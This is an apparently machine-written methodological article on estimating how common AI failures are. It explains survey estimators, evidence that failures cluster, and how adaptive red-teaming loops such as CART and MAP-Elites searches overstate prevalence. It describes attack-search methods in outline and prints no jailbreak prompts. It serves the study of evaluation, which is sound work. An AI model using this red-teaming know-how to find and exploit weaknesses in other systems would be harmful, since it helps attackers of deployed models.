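# Adaptive sampling for finding clustered AI failures and estimating how common they are

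## Failure rates, random samples and selection probabilities

In adaptive sampling, surveyors use their early observations to choose where to look next. This suits things that are rare and clustered. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, describes a survey of an endangered bird. Observers detect none at most sites, but where they see one, neighbouring sites often have more, so they should probably search those too.

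In red teaming, testers (or other AI models working for them) try inputs on a system to make it misbehave, and when one input works they try variations on it. This finds failures quickly, but it makes the share of tests that failed a poor measure of how common failures are, because most of the tests used inputs that were likely to fail. Survey statisticians dealt with this problem long before language models existed. Their corrections rest on a small body of theory about random samples and the chance each item has of being included in one.

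### What a failure rate refers to

A failure here is an input for which the system's output breaks a stated criterion. A stated judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model with grading instructions, decides whether it does. When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. If 0.2% of inputs really fail, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, the expected measured rate is about 1.2%. That is about six times the true rate, and a larger sample would not reduce this bias.

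Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and pass on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With the randomness switched off and one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. With the randomness on and 10,000 answers per request, 74% drew at least one. A prompt therefore has a probability of failing, and anyone who says that it "fails" has to give the settings and the number of tries.

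The reference distribution is the pool or stream of inputs that a failure rate describes, such as all the messages users send to a chatbot in a month. Prevalence is the share of those inputs on which the model fails. A statement like "this model fails 2% of the time" is meaningful only if the distribution is specified, because the same model may fail on almost no cooking questions but on most prompts that an attacker has spent a week refining.

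A failure rate also depends on the unit counted. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear in around 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The two figures differ by a factor of five but don't conflict, because one counts users and the other counts messages. These are rates of user behavior, but the choice of unit affects rates of model failure too. OpenAI also gave scores on sets of deliberately hard conversations, and warned that error rates there "are not representative of average production traffic".

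In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) state their reference distribution properly. They sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that turn, had a new model write the next reply, and ran fixed graders over the replies. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee and enterprise traffic, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic. They also compared their forecasts with those from an older kind of test, which uses production prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. The comparison covered misbehaviours whose real rate later changed by at least half and for which both methods gave a forecast. Forecasts from the uniform sample got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the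 older test, which is close to chance.

A reference distribution has to cover the conditions under which the system runs, including its tools, as well as the prompts. For a misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about the attack success rate, the share of a red-teaming campaign's attempts that count as successful. It estimates something definite only once the testers have stated the success criterion, the distribution of attack goals and the conditions of the attack.

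### How far a random sample goes

In this example, the reference distribution is a pool of 100,000 prompts. Exactly 200 of them fail, so the prevalence is 0.2%. The failures fall into four groups of 50, and the prompts within a group closely resemble one another. Each group also has 60 bordering prompts, which are similar to the failing ones but do not fail. The other 99,560 prompts do not fail and do not resemble the failing ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, each prompt either always fails or never fails, and the judge makes no errors. The tester does not know any of these numbers.

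The plain approach is a simple random sample, in which every prompt has the same chance of selection. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts this way will find two failures on average. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one, follows from the binomial formula:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.002 × 0.998/1,000) ≈ 0.0014

That is 0.14 percentage points on a true rate of 0.2%. About one such sample in seven contains no failures, and about one in seven contains four or more, which makes the estimate at least double the true rate. A simple random sample gives an equally accurate estimate whether the 200 failures sit in four clumps or are scattered across the pool.

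Solving the formula for n gives the number of tests needed. When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, so n ≈ p/ε², where ε is the standard error the tester will accept. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for a system that is right 99.999% of the time. With p = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁶, n is 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹², or ten million tests.

The formula implies that a standard error of one tenth of the true rate requires about 100/p tests, enough to expect a hundred failures. For the pool of 100,000 prompts, that means 50,000 draws, or about 33,000 (a third of the pool) if the tester never draws the same prompt twice. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure lower than 100/p for an event of probability 10⁻⁵, around a million samples, but this is only meant to produce enough occurrences to estimate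 the probability at all. A million samples would yield ten occurrences on average and a standard error of about a third of the rate.

Even rates this low matter when a system is heavily used. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Unequal chances, and how to undo them

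The obvious way to use fewer tests is to concentrate them where failures seem likely. Survey statisticians have long accepted this, provided the tester knows the selection probabilities.

A sampling design assigns a probability to every possible sample. The inclusion probability of unit i, written πᵢ, is the probability that the sample includes that unit. In the simple random sample above, πᵢ is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 for every prompt.

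An estimator is design-unbiased if the average of its estimates over every sample the design could produce, weighted by each sample's probability, equals the true value for any population. Thompson stresses that this property comes from the way the surveyor selected the sample and requires no assumption about the population. That is attractive for AI testing, where assumptions about how failures are spread across possible prompts are hard to defend.

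The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson (a different Thompson) published in 1952, divides each observed value by the unit's inclusion probability. Let yᵢ be 1 if prompt i fails and 0 if it does not, so that the total number of failures is τ = Σyᵢ. Let Iᵢ be 1 if prompt i enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimator is

τ̂ = Σ Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

with the sum running over the whole pool, although only sampled prompts contribute. The yᵢ are fixed facts about the pool, and chance enters only through the Iᵢ. The average value of Iᵢ is πᵢ by definition, so the average of τ̂ is Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σyᵢ = τ. Dividing by the size of the pool turns the total into a prevalence. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, give the usual reading of 1/πᵢ, the unit's weight, as the number of units in the population that it represents. Each failure in the simple random sample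 stands for 100 prompts, and two failures stand for 200.

The proof requires every πᵢ to be above zero. If some prompts have no chance of selection, the estimate leaves out their failures, and no weighting can correct for that.

The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is nine years older than Horvitz-Thompson. The tester makes n independent draws with replacement, picking unit i with probability qᵢ each time. The estimate is the average of yᵢ/qᵢ over the n draws. Since a single draw yields yᵢ/qᵢ with probability qᵢ, its expected value is Σ qᵢ × yᵢ/qᵢ = τ, as before. A unit drawn twice counts twice, whereas Horvitz-Thompson uses each distinct unit once. With independent draws, the probability that unit i is drawn at least once is πᵢ = 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ.

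Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a lesson from a university statistics course, has an example small enough to check by hand. Three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. A surveyor makes two draws with replacement, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 per draw. The inclusion probabilities are then 0.51, 0.36 and 0.75. If farms 1 and 2 come up, Hansen-Hurwitz gives (11/0.3 + 6/0.2)/2 = 33.33 and Horvitz-Thompson gives 11/0.51 + 6/0.36 = 38.24. The full list of outcomes is short:

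| Farms drawn | Probability | Hansen-Hurwitz | Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 twice | 0.09 | 36.67 | 21.57 |
| 2 twice | 0.04 | 30.00 | 16.67 |
| 3 twice | 0.25 | 50.00 | 33.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 33.33 | 38.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 43.33 | 54.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 50.00 |
| Average | | 42 | 42 |
| Variance | | 34.67 | 146.46 |

Both estimators average exactly 42. Multiplying the plain mean of the two draws by three, without correcting for the probabilities, would give 51 on average, because the draws favor the biggest farm. Hansen-Hurwitz has the smaller variance here because the draw probabilities are roughly proportional to the harvests, so the ratios yᵢ/qᵢ are fairly close together (36.67, 30 and 50). Samples in which the same farm is drawn twice increase the variance of Horvitz-Thompson, because its sum then includes only one farm.

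The same correction works on the prompt pool. Suppose the tester suspects 1,000 of the prompts, which include one whole group of 50 failures. The tester randomly selects and tests 500 of these suspect prompts and 500 of the remaining 99,000. On average this finds 25 failures among the suspects and fewer than one elsewhere, so about 2.6% of tests fail, thirteen times the prevalence. But each suspect prompt had an inclusion probability of 0.5 and so gets a weight of 2, while each of the others gets a weight of 198. The weighted count of failures averages 50 + 150 = 200, the true number in the pool.

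This design increases the yield (the number of failures found) but makes the estimate slightly less precise. The standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for simple random sampling. It is larger because three quarters of the failures lie outside the suspect set, where the tester now runs only 500 tests, and each failure found there adds 198 prompts to the estimated total. The variance is about 1.5 times that of simple random sampling, a ratio statisticians call the design effect.

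*Basu's elephants* (Sheen, 2024) retells an old statisticians' joke that shows an extreme case of this. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The circus statistician insists on a random design, so they give Sambo, the average-sized elephant, a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 a chance of 1/4,900. If Sambo is selected, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If Jumbo, one of the other 49, is selected, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is design-unbiased, but no single estimate is close to the true total. Unbiasedness is useful, but it is a property of the average over many repetitions, and a tester usually draws only one sample.

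### When the search follows the failures

Everything so far requires numerical values for πᵢ or qᵢ, which the tester with a hunch had chosen in advance. Suppose the tester instead draws 1,000 prompts at random and, whenever one fails, tests its neighbours, then the neighbours of any of those that fail. A failing prompt now enters the sample if the initial draw includes any of the 50 prompts in its group, so its inclusion probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.4, while that of a harmless prompt far from any group stays at 0.01. The selection probabilities now depend on which prompts fail, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

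Even in this simple case, the tester can't calculate the inclusion probability of every prompt in the sample. A harmless prompt on the border of one group might also border another group that the search never reached, and its inclusion probability depends on both. Thompson points out this problem and modifies both estimators to avoid it.

Selection probabilities are much harder to compute in automated red teaming. In the system described in *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes test prompts, a second grades the target's replies, and earlier results influence both the choice of risk category and the wording of the next prompt. To compute πᵢ, the chance that a particular prompt got tested, someone would have to go through every history the run might have had, multiply the probability of each history by the probability that the model would then write exactly that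 prompt, and add up the products. *CART* does not attempt this calculation, so a tester with its list of failures has no πᵢ to divide by. Zhang and colleagues write that their policy deliberately concentrates on weaknesses and that the failure counts "are not estimates of failure prevalence in deployment".

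## Evidence that AI failures cluster

Testing near a known failure is useful only if failures cluster, meaning that an input close to a failing one fails more often than an input drawn at random. Failures cluster strongly in the pool of 100,000 prompts. If we count the other 49 prompts in a failing prompt's group and the 60 on the group's border as its neighbours, 49 of the 109 neighbours fail, or 45%, compared with 0.2% of the whole pool.

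The ratio of those two rates, about 225 here, is one measure of clustering. Another is the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two inputs from the same group. If a share p of all inputs fail, two inputs from one group both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the chance that a neighbour of a failing input also fails:

p + ρ(1 − p)

When failures are rare, even a small correlation between neighbours makes failures much more common near a known failure. If the overall failure rate p is 0.2% and the correlation ρ is 0.1, a neighbour of a failure fails about 10% of the time, fifty times the overall rate.

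Both measures depend on which prompts count as close. Two prompts might count as close because they fill the same slot of a template with the same value, because one is a light rewrite of the other, or because a text-embedding model places them near each other. The same failures can look clustered under one definition and scattered under another.

### The claim in software testing

Software testers claimed decades ago that program failures cluster. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a program's failure rate from its failure pattern, meaning where the failing inputs lie and what shape they form. It cites several earlier studies in which failing inputs tended to form contiguous regions.

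*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) describes a program that should check whether x + y > 4 but, because of a typo, checks whether x + y > 3. If x and y each range from 0 to 10, the program fails only in a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the input space. Once the input (2.2, 2.2) has passed, (2.1, 2.1) is a poor choice for the next test because it is likely to pass too.

Their method, adaptive random testing, therefore spreads the tests out. Before each test, it generates ten random candidates and runs the one whose nearest already-tested input is farthest away. On 12 small numerical programs with planted errors, this reduced the average number of tests needed to find a first failure by 1% to 52%, and by over 30% for nine of the programs.

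Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, judged the method much less favorably after trying it on 3,727 programs with planted errors. For small test sets of a fixed size, it did only slightly better than random testing, and calculating the distances took so long that they thought the method impractical in most situations. Later work, such as *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), tries to speed up those calculations. Their speed matters less when testing language models, because generating one reply takes far more computation than comparing two stored vectors.

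Spreading tests apart and searching near known failures both follow from the assumption that failures cluster. While every test has passed, the inputs near those tests probably pass too, so the tester should move away from them. Once a test fails, the inputs near it are the best place to look for more failures. Chen and colleagues count only the tests up to the first failure because developers normally stop there and fix the bug. A red team that wants more examples of a known failure should keep testing near it.

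### Failures that share a template value

For numerical programs, distance is easy to define. For prompts it isn't, and the clearest evidence of clustering comes from prompts that researchers built from numbers. Kim and colleagues turned nine grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates, with slots for names, objects and quantities. Each template has about 100,000 versions. They ran three fairly small models on the versions, took a majority vote over several answers to each, and counted how often each slot value appeared among the failures. In three cases a single value accounted for most of them:

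| Model | Slot value | Share of failures | Share of all versions | Failure rate relative to template average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water | 86% | 1 in 15 | 13 times |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | 1 in 31 | 25 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | field area of 35 | 81% | 1 in 9 | 7 times |

The wrong answers have recognisable causes. Qwen converts the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for. gpt-oss calculates two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24, and Gemini gets 35 × 43 wrong.

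These failures cluster among prompts that share the same value, not among prompts with similar numbers. The field areas run from 10 to 50 in steps of five, and the eight values other than 35, including 30 and 40, together account for the remaining 19% of Gemini's failures. The failures are also spread roughly evenly across the values of slots such as the person's name, the drink and the location. A tester who defined neighbours as "prompts about the same person" would have found almost no clustering.

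To summarise the other cases, Kim and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the share of a slot's failures that would have to move to other values to make the spread even. It is 0 when the failures are spread evenly and close to 1 when they all share one of many values. They report the slots with the largest distances for each of the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to measure. The largest distance in each combination ranges from 0.21 to 0.98, with a median of 0.87. The lowest is for Gemini on a popcorn problem, which it gets wrong 2.6% of the time. Clustering is common in this set but not universal, and combinations with no failures are left out.

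Majority voting makes the pattern sharper by removing occasional slips. If a model answers one version wrongly 20% of the time, the majority vote over 16 answers will be wrong less than 1% of the time, even counting ties as wrong, as this experiment did. If the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the vote will be wrong more than 99% of the time. The remaining failures are mostly ones the model makes consistently, and those tend to have a cause in the input.

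Small numbers explain part of the sharpening, though. On a template about fog crossing a city, Qwen's failure rate falls from 0.18% with 4 votes to 0.02% with 16, or from about 160 failures to about 20. One slot in that template has 70 possible values. If failures landed on those values at random, the total variation distance would average about 0.26 with 160 failures and 0.75 with 20, because 20 failures would leave most values with none. The largest distance on this template rose from 0.63 to 0.91, so the failures cluster well beyond chance, but the rise is weak evidence that voting concentrates them. The shares in the table are more convincing, because chance would not put over 80% of a template's failures on one value.

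### Rewrites and embeddings

Most prompts don't come from templates, so testers need another definition of closeness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested small rewrites, using a benchmark of 136 families of four prompts, all on tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. Prompts in a family pose the same kind of task with different names, wording or layout. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

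Among the 12 best models, the intraclass correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20. In 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at least one prompt, it failed only one of the four. Kelly and colleagues conclude that failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing similar ones. The correlation is indeed weak, but it would still help a tester find failures. For a model that fails 6% of prompts, the formula above gives a failure rate of roughly 15% to 25% among rewrites of a failing prompt.

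The benchmark probably also understates how much failures cluster in ordinary prompts. The researchers kept a rewrite only if at least one model in their trial panel had failed it, which removed the families that every model finds easy. That makes the remaining families more alike and lowers the correlation within them.

Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three versions had 11 failed runs combined. Some detail changed in the rewriting made that version hard.

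Embeddings give the most convenient definition of closeness between prompts, because a tester can compute them for any pool of prompts. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) studied what makes prompts close in this sense, using two large collections of benchmark questions. Of each question's 100 nearest neighbours, 95.5% came from the same benchmark in one collection and 97.3% in the other. They also compared questions within the same benchmark and, where labels allowed, the same subject, measuring difficulty by the share of models that solved each question. A question's ten nearest neighbours were closer to it in difficulty than random questions from its group were, but only by 4% in one collection and 25% in the other. Embedding distance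 mostly reflects topic, so it is useful when a model is bad at a whole topic but much less useful for finding the questions within a topic that the model will fail.

*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports an apparently much stronger link. On two benchmarks, a set of models performed less similarly on two questions the further apart the questions' embeddings were, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88. However, the analysis grouped pairs of questions by distance, and a trend across groups can be very clear even when individual pairs vary widely. Better algorithms don't seem to improve predictions much. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), trained predictors were barely better than a plain average over nearest neighbours at predicting which models would answer a question correctly.

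Information about failures gives better groupings than prompt text does. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that embeddings of the prompt alone lump together different kinds of error on the same topic, so it embeds the prompt together with the model's error. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which models fail them, and found this more informative than the text of the task. About 87% of its groups contained tasks from more than one benchmark. Both methods need test results, so a tester can't use a model's error to decide whether an untested prompt is close to a known failure. Results from older models are more practical if someone has already run those models on the same pool.

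### Maps of harmful behaviour

These studies mainly concern wrong answers. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead looked for clusters of harmful replies. A language model scores each prompt on how indirect the request is and how much authority the writer claims, and these two scores determine its cell on a 25-by-25 grid. Two judge models then rate the reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest rating is the prompt's "alignment deviation". The researchers call a contiguous region of cells above 0.5 a basin.

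To fill the grid they used MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that keeps the best solution found in each cell. It started from 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 rounds. In each round it altered a prompt already on the map, tested the result, and kept it if it scored higher than the prompt then in its cell. The three main models gave very different maps:

- For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells were above the threshold.
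- For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 were, in scattered patches.
- For GPT-5-Mini, none of about 450 were.

The search itself helps produce these regions. Each cell shows the worst reply found there, which may be far from typical. For Llama-3-8B, 15,000 rounds over 394 cells is an average of 38 tries per cell. If only 5% of the prompts in a cell drew a harmful reply, 38 independent tries would still find at least one 86% of the time, and the cell would count as part of a basin. Half of the alterations also shift a prompt along one of the two axes, so the search tends to copy a successful attack into nearby cells, and the resulting region may be many versions of one attack.

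The effect of the search method is visible in the results for GPT-OSS-20B. PAIR, a method in which an attacking model repeatedly refines its prompt, had the same budget of 15,000 queries and put 73 of 395 cells above the threshold. That is 18%, compared with 64% for MAP-Elites on the same model. (The comparison needs some caution, since the same table credits another method with 173 cells above the threshold on Llama-3-8B when its coverage implies only about 45 filled cells.)

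Another problem is that the axes describe how someone asks but not what they ask for, so a request for malware and a request for medical advice can share a cell. Random prompts filled only 33 of the 625 cells for Llama-3-8B, which suggests that most of its map describes unusual phrasings. The clean result for GPT-5-Mini also depends on the threshold. Its highest score was 0.50 and its average was 0.47, so at least 70% of its filled cells would have been above a threshold of 0.4.

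The maps are still good evidence that some models can give harmful replies under many framings, and that such replies are much harder to find in other models. They don't show that a prompt near a failing one is likely to fail. To show that, Munshi and colleagues would have to draw prompts at random within each cell and report the share that fail.

### A check for clustering

Testers can run that kind of check on their own system. They need some known failures, an estimate of the overall failure rate from a random sample, and one or more definitions of a neighbour, fixed before they see any results. For each known failure, they pick, say, 20 neighbours at random and test them with the same settings and judge. Then, for each definition, they compare the failure rate among the neighbours with the overall rate.

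This takes only 200 tests per definition if the tester starts with ten known failures and tests 20 neighbours of each. If the overall failure rate is 0.2% and failures do not cluster, those tests will find 0.4 failures on average. Even a 5% failure rate among neighbours would produce ten on average, which is easy to tell apart from chance. The tester should also look at each of the ten neighbourhoods separately, because a high average may come from one or two of them.

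When testers use embeddings to find neighbours, a comparison with random prompts on the same topic is also useful. If those prompts fail as often as the nearest neighbours, the tester could sample by topic without computing distances. If results already exist for a whole pool, the tester can also shuffle the passes and failures among the prompts a thousand times, recomputing the neighbour rate each time. *FailureScope* used a version of this test, shuffling each model's results separately to keep its pass rate the same. The shuffled results show how much apparent clustering arises by chance, including the small-number effect that inflates total variation distances.

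The known failures should come from a random sample if possible. If they come from a red-teaming campaign, the check applies only to the kinds of failure that campaign found. Testers should also read some of the failures themselves, because a judge's mistakes can cluster too. A judge that wrongly flags every answer about drug doses will produce a tight cluster of apparent failures even if the model answers correctly.

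## How searching near past successes distorts the measured rate

Automated red-teaming systems exploit clustering by using each failure they find to decide where to test next. The share of tests that find a failure then depends mostly on how the search works and hardly at all on how common failures are.

### The parts of a red-teaming loop

Most of these systems have five parts:

- a set of starting prompts, often from public benchmarks
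- a rule that picks an earlier prompt or topic to follow up, known as the parent
- a rewriting step, in which a language model usually turns the parent into a new test
- a judge that decides whether the target's reply counts as a failure
- an archive of results, which steers the rule towards parents that have produced failures

CART, the system that Zhang and colleagues released in September 2026, has 4,090 starting cases, most of them from public benchmarks. Its rule picks a risk category, such as hallucination or prompt injection, instead of a single parent prompt. It tries each of 12 categories once and then relies mainly on Thompson sampling. For a category with f failures in n tests, the rule draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which has mean (f + 1)/(n + 2). The category with the highest draw gets the next test. The average draw is 4/7 for a category with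 three failures in five tests, 1/7 for one with no failures in five, and 1/2 for an untested one. The rule therefore favours categories that have failed often but still occasionally tries neglected ones. CART also instructs the model that writes the tests to vary details such as the language and setting so that it doesn't produce near-copies.

The tests quickly concentrate in a few categories. In a run of 99 tests, the opening scan of 12 categories found no failures, and the first failure came on test 13. Of the 87 tests after the scan, 58 went to the two weakest categories. An even split across all 12 would have given those two about 15. Zhang and colleagues say their warning about prevalence also applies to these shares of the tests.

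### What the success rate converges to

Suppose the archive already holds some failures, and every new test is a randomly chosen neighbour of one of them. Let sⱼ be the share of failure j's neighbours that fail, and let wⱼ be the share of tests that use j as the parent. A test with parent j fails with probability sⱼ, so over a long run the observed failure rate tends to

Σ wⱼsⱼ

This formula does not include prevalence. If 60% of every parent's neighbours fail, the loop's failure rate will be about 60% whether the prevalence is 1% or 0.01%.

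Prevalence affects how long it takes to find the first failure. Random search needs 100 tests on average if 1% of inputs fail, and 10,000 if 0.01% do. If the tester counts those tests too, the measured rate is lower for the rarer problem at first, but the difference shrinks as testing continues. After another 100,000 tests near known failures, the two rates would be about 60% and 55%. A campaign that starts from prompts already known to cause failures skips the random search, so prevalence doesn't affect its measured rate even at first.

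In the pool of 100,000 prompts, 49 of a failing prompt's 109 neighbours fail, so the loop's rate tends to 45%. If the developer fixes three of the four groups of failures, prevalence falls from 0.2% to 0.05%, but a loop that finds the remaining group still ends up at 45%. Conversely, a rewriting model that stays closer to its parent prompts could raise the loop's rate without any change in the system under test.

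The weights wⱼ usually push the rate up further. If half of the known failures have 80% failing neighbours and the other half have 20%, using all of them equally gives a rate of 50%. A rule that picks from the first half nine times out of ten gives 74%. If each category had a fixed failure rate, pure Thompson sampling would eventually run nearly all its tests in the category with the highest one, and the overall rate would approach that category's rate. Software fuzzers, which mutate inputs that have already reached new code, have a similar bias, as do surveys in which recruitment depends on the outcome.

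Mixing in some random tests does not make the overall failure rate a valid estimate of prevalence. If 10% of tests are random draws from the reference distribution and the rest each have a 60% chance of failing, the overall rate is 54.1% at a prevalence of 1% and 54.001% at a prevalence of 0.01%. The random draws alone still give a valid estimate, but only if the tester recorded which tests were random.

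CART's results show that an adaptive loop can settle at a stable failure rate that depends on the models used in the loop. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write tests for Kimi K2.6 in seven runs, each with a different judge model. Averaged over the runs, the cumulative failure rate was 57.73% after 225 tests and 57.83% after 285. They take this as evidence that the rate becomes stable with a larger budget. It does, but the individual runs levelled off at rates from 27.7% to 77.0% for the same target. When they also varied the model that writes the tests, the 49 combinations gave rates from 8.1% to 77.0%, while sending the stored prompts unchanged gave 0% to 5.5%. The choice of test writer accounted for 74% of the variation among the 49 rates. The loop would settle at a stable rate whatever the true prevalence of failures, so stability doesn't show that the rate is an accurate estimate of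 prevalence.

### A random sample plus its follow-ups

A more careful tester might start with a random sample and search only around the failures it contains, as in the earlier example with 1,000 initial prompts. That tester finds a given group of 50 failures with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

With four groups, the tester finds 1.58 of them on average, or 79 failures. Finding a group adds about 108 tests, for the rest of its failures and the harmless prompts on its border, so the average total is 1,171 tests. Dividing 79 by 1,171 gives a pooled rate of 6.7%, about 34 times the true rate of 0.2%.

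The individual outcomes are no better:

| Groups found | Probability | Failures | Tests (average) | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 35% | 50 | 1,108 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 34% | 100 | 1,216 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 150 | 1,324 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 2% | 200 | 1,433 | 14.0% |

The pooled rate is either zero or at least 22 times too high. It also changes with the size of the initial sample. The average number of failures divided by the average number of tests is about 8% with 100 initial prompts and 1.9% with 10,000. Two teams using the same procedure to test the same model on the same pool could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of four because they chose different initial sample sizes.

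The usual standard error is also too small here. Treating the 1,171 tests as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, but the rates in the table have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. To learn how much the result varies, the tester has to repeat the campaign from the start with a different operator or random seed.

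The follow-up tests are still worth running because they raise the average number of failures found from 2 to 79. The first 1,000 prompts remain a simple random sample, so the share of them that failed is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, though it doesn't use the other 77 failures.

### How large the gap is in practice

OpenAI publishes failure rates for the same models on both selected prompts and representative traffic. Its "challenging prompts" are production conversations in which earlier models did badly, so the test set is selected for past failures even without an adaptive sampling loop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 17.8% on the challenging harassment prompts. For representative traffic, it estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would break the harassment policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower.

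The 17.8% is a rough figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges the harassment and hate tests into one, on which GPT-5.5 has no failures. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and the version of GPT-5.5 may also have changed.

Sexual content gives a cleaner comparison, because both figures come from the GPT-5.6 card. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, fails on 5.2% of the challenging prompts, and OpenAI forecasts failures on 0.07% of production turns, a rate about 74 times lower. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, failures on the challenging prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, while the estimate for representative traffic rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The fall is small enough to be noise. OpenAI found the rise statistically significant, but used a lenient test that did not correct for the number of categories compared.

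These production figures are forecasts. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the rates observed after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

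To make the comparison fairer to the challenging prompts, they also fitted a line for each category relating earlier models' scores on those prompts to the same models' production rates, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. The uniform sample still came closer to the actual production rate in six of nine categories. Its advantage in predicting the direction of large changes rests on 12 of 13 correct predictions against 7 of 13, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

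Simulating GPT-5.4's deployment predicted its rates of misbehavior about as well overall as the simpler method of assuming they would match the previous model's. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the bias this introduces.

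### The wrong reference distribution

A failure rate can mislead even when nobody has searched near past failures. A fixed benchmark has no feedback loop, and a random sample from it gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on that benchmark. The estimate becomes misleading when people treat it as the failure rate for users.

Kaur describes an extreme case in which a tester can draw any number of prompts from a benchmark and see no failures, while the system fails on nearly everything users ask. This happens if the failures occur on prompts that the benchmark almost never includes but users send all the time. To rule it out, the tester needs some assumption about how the distribution of benchmark prompts relates to the distribution of user prompts.

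Kaur also measured how far apart the distributions are by comparing two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public chat dataset. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, and 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with real queries. Some of that gap probably reflects the variety of ordinary queries, which may not resemble each other much either. Kaur adds that the result covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks could still be close to what attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

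A public collection of ordinary chats does better as a stand-in for production traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people shared voluntarily in 2023 and 2024, and had newer OpenAI models write the final replies. They compared the failure rates with those in production and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations.

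For ordinary chat, using conversations two or three years out of date distorted the rate far less than selecting for past failures did. This does not hold for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use than in the others, probably because WildChat contains few conversations of that kind.

### What counts as a success

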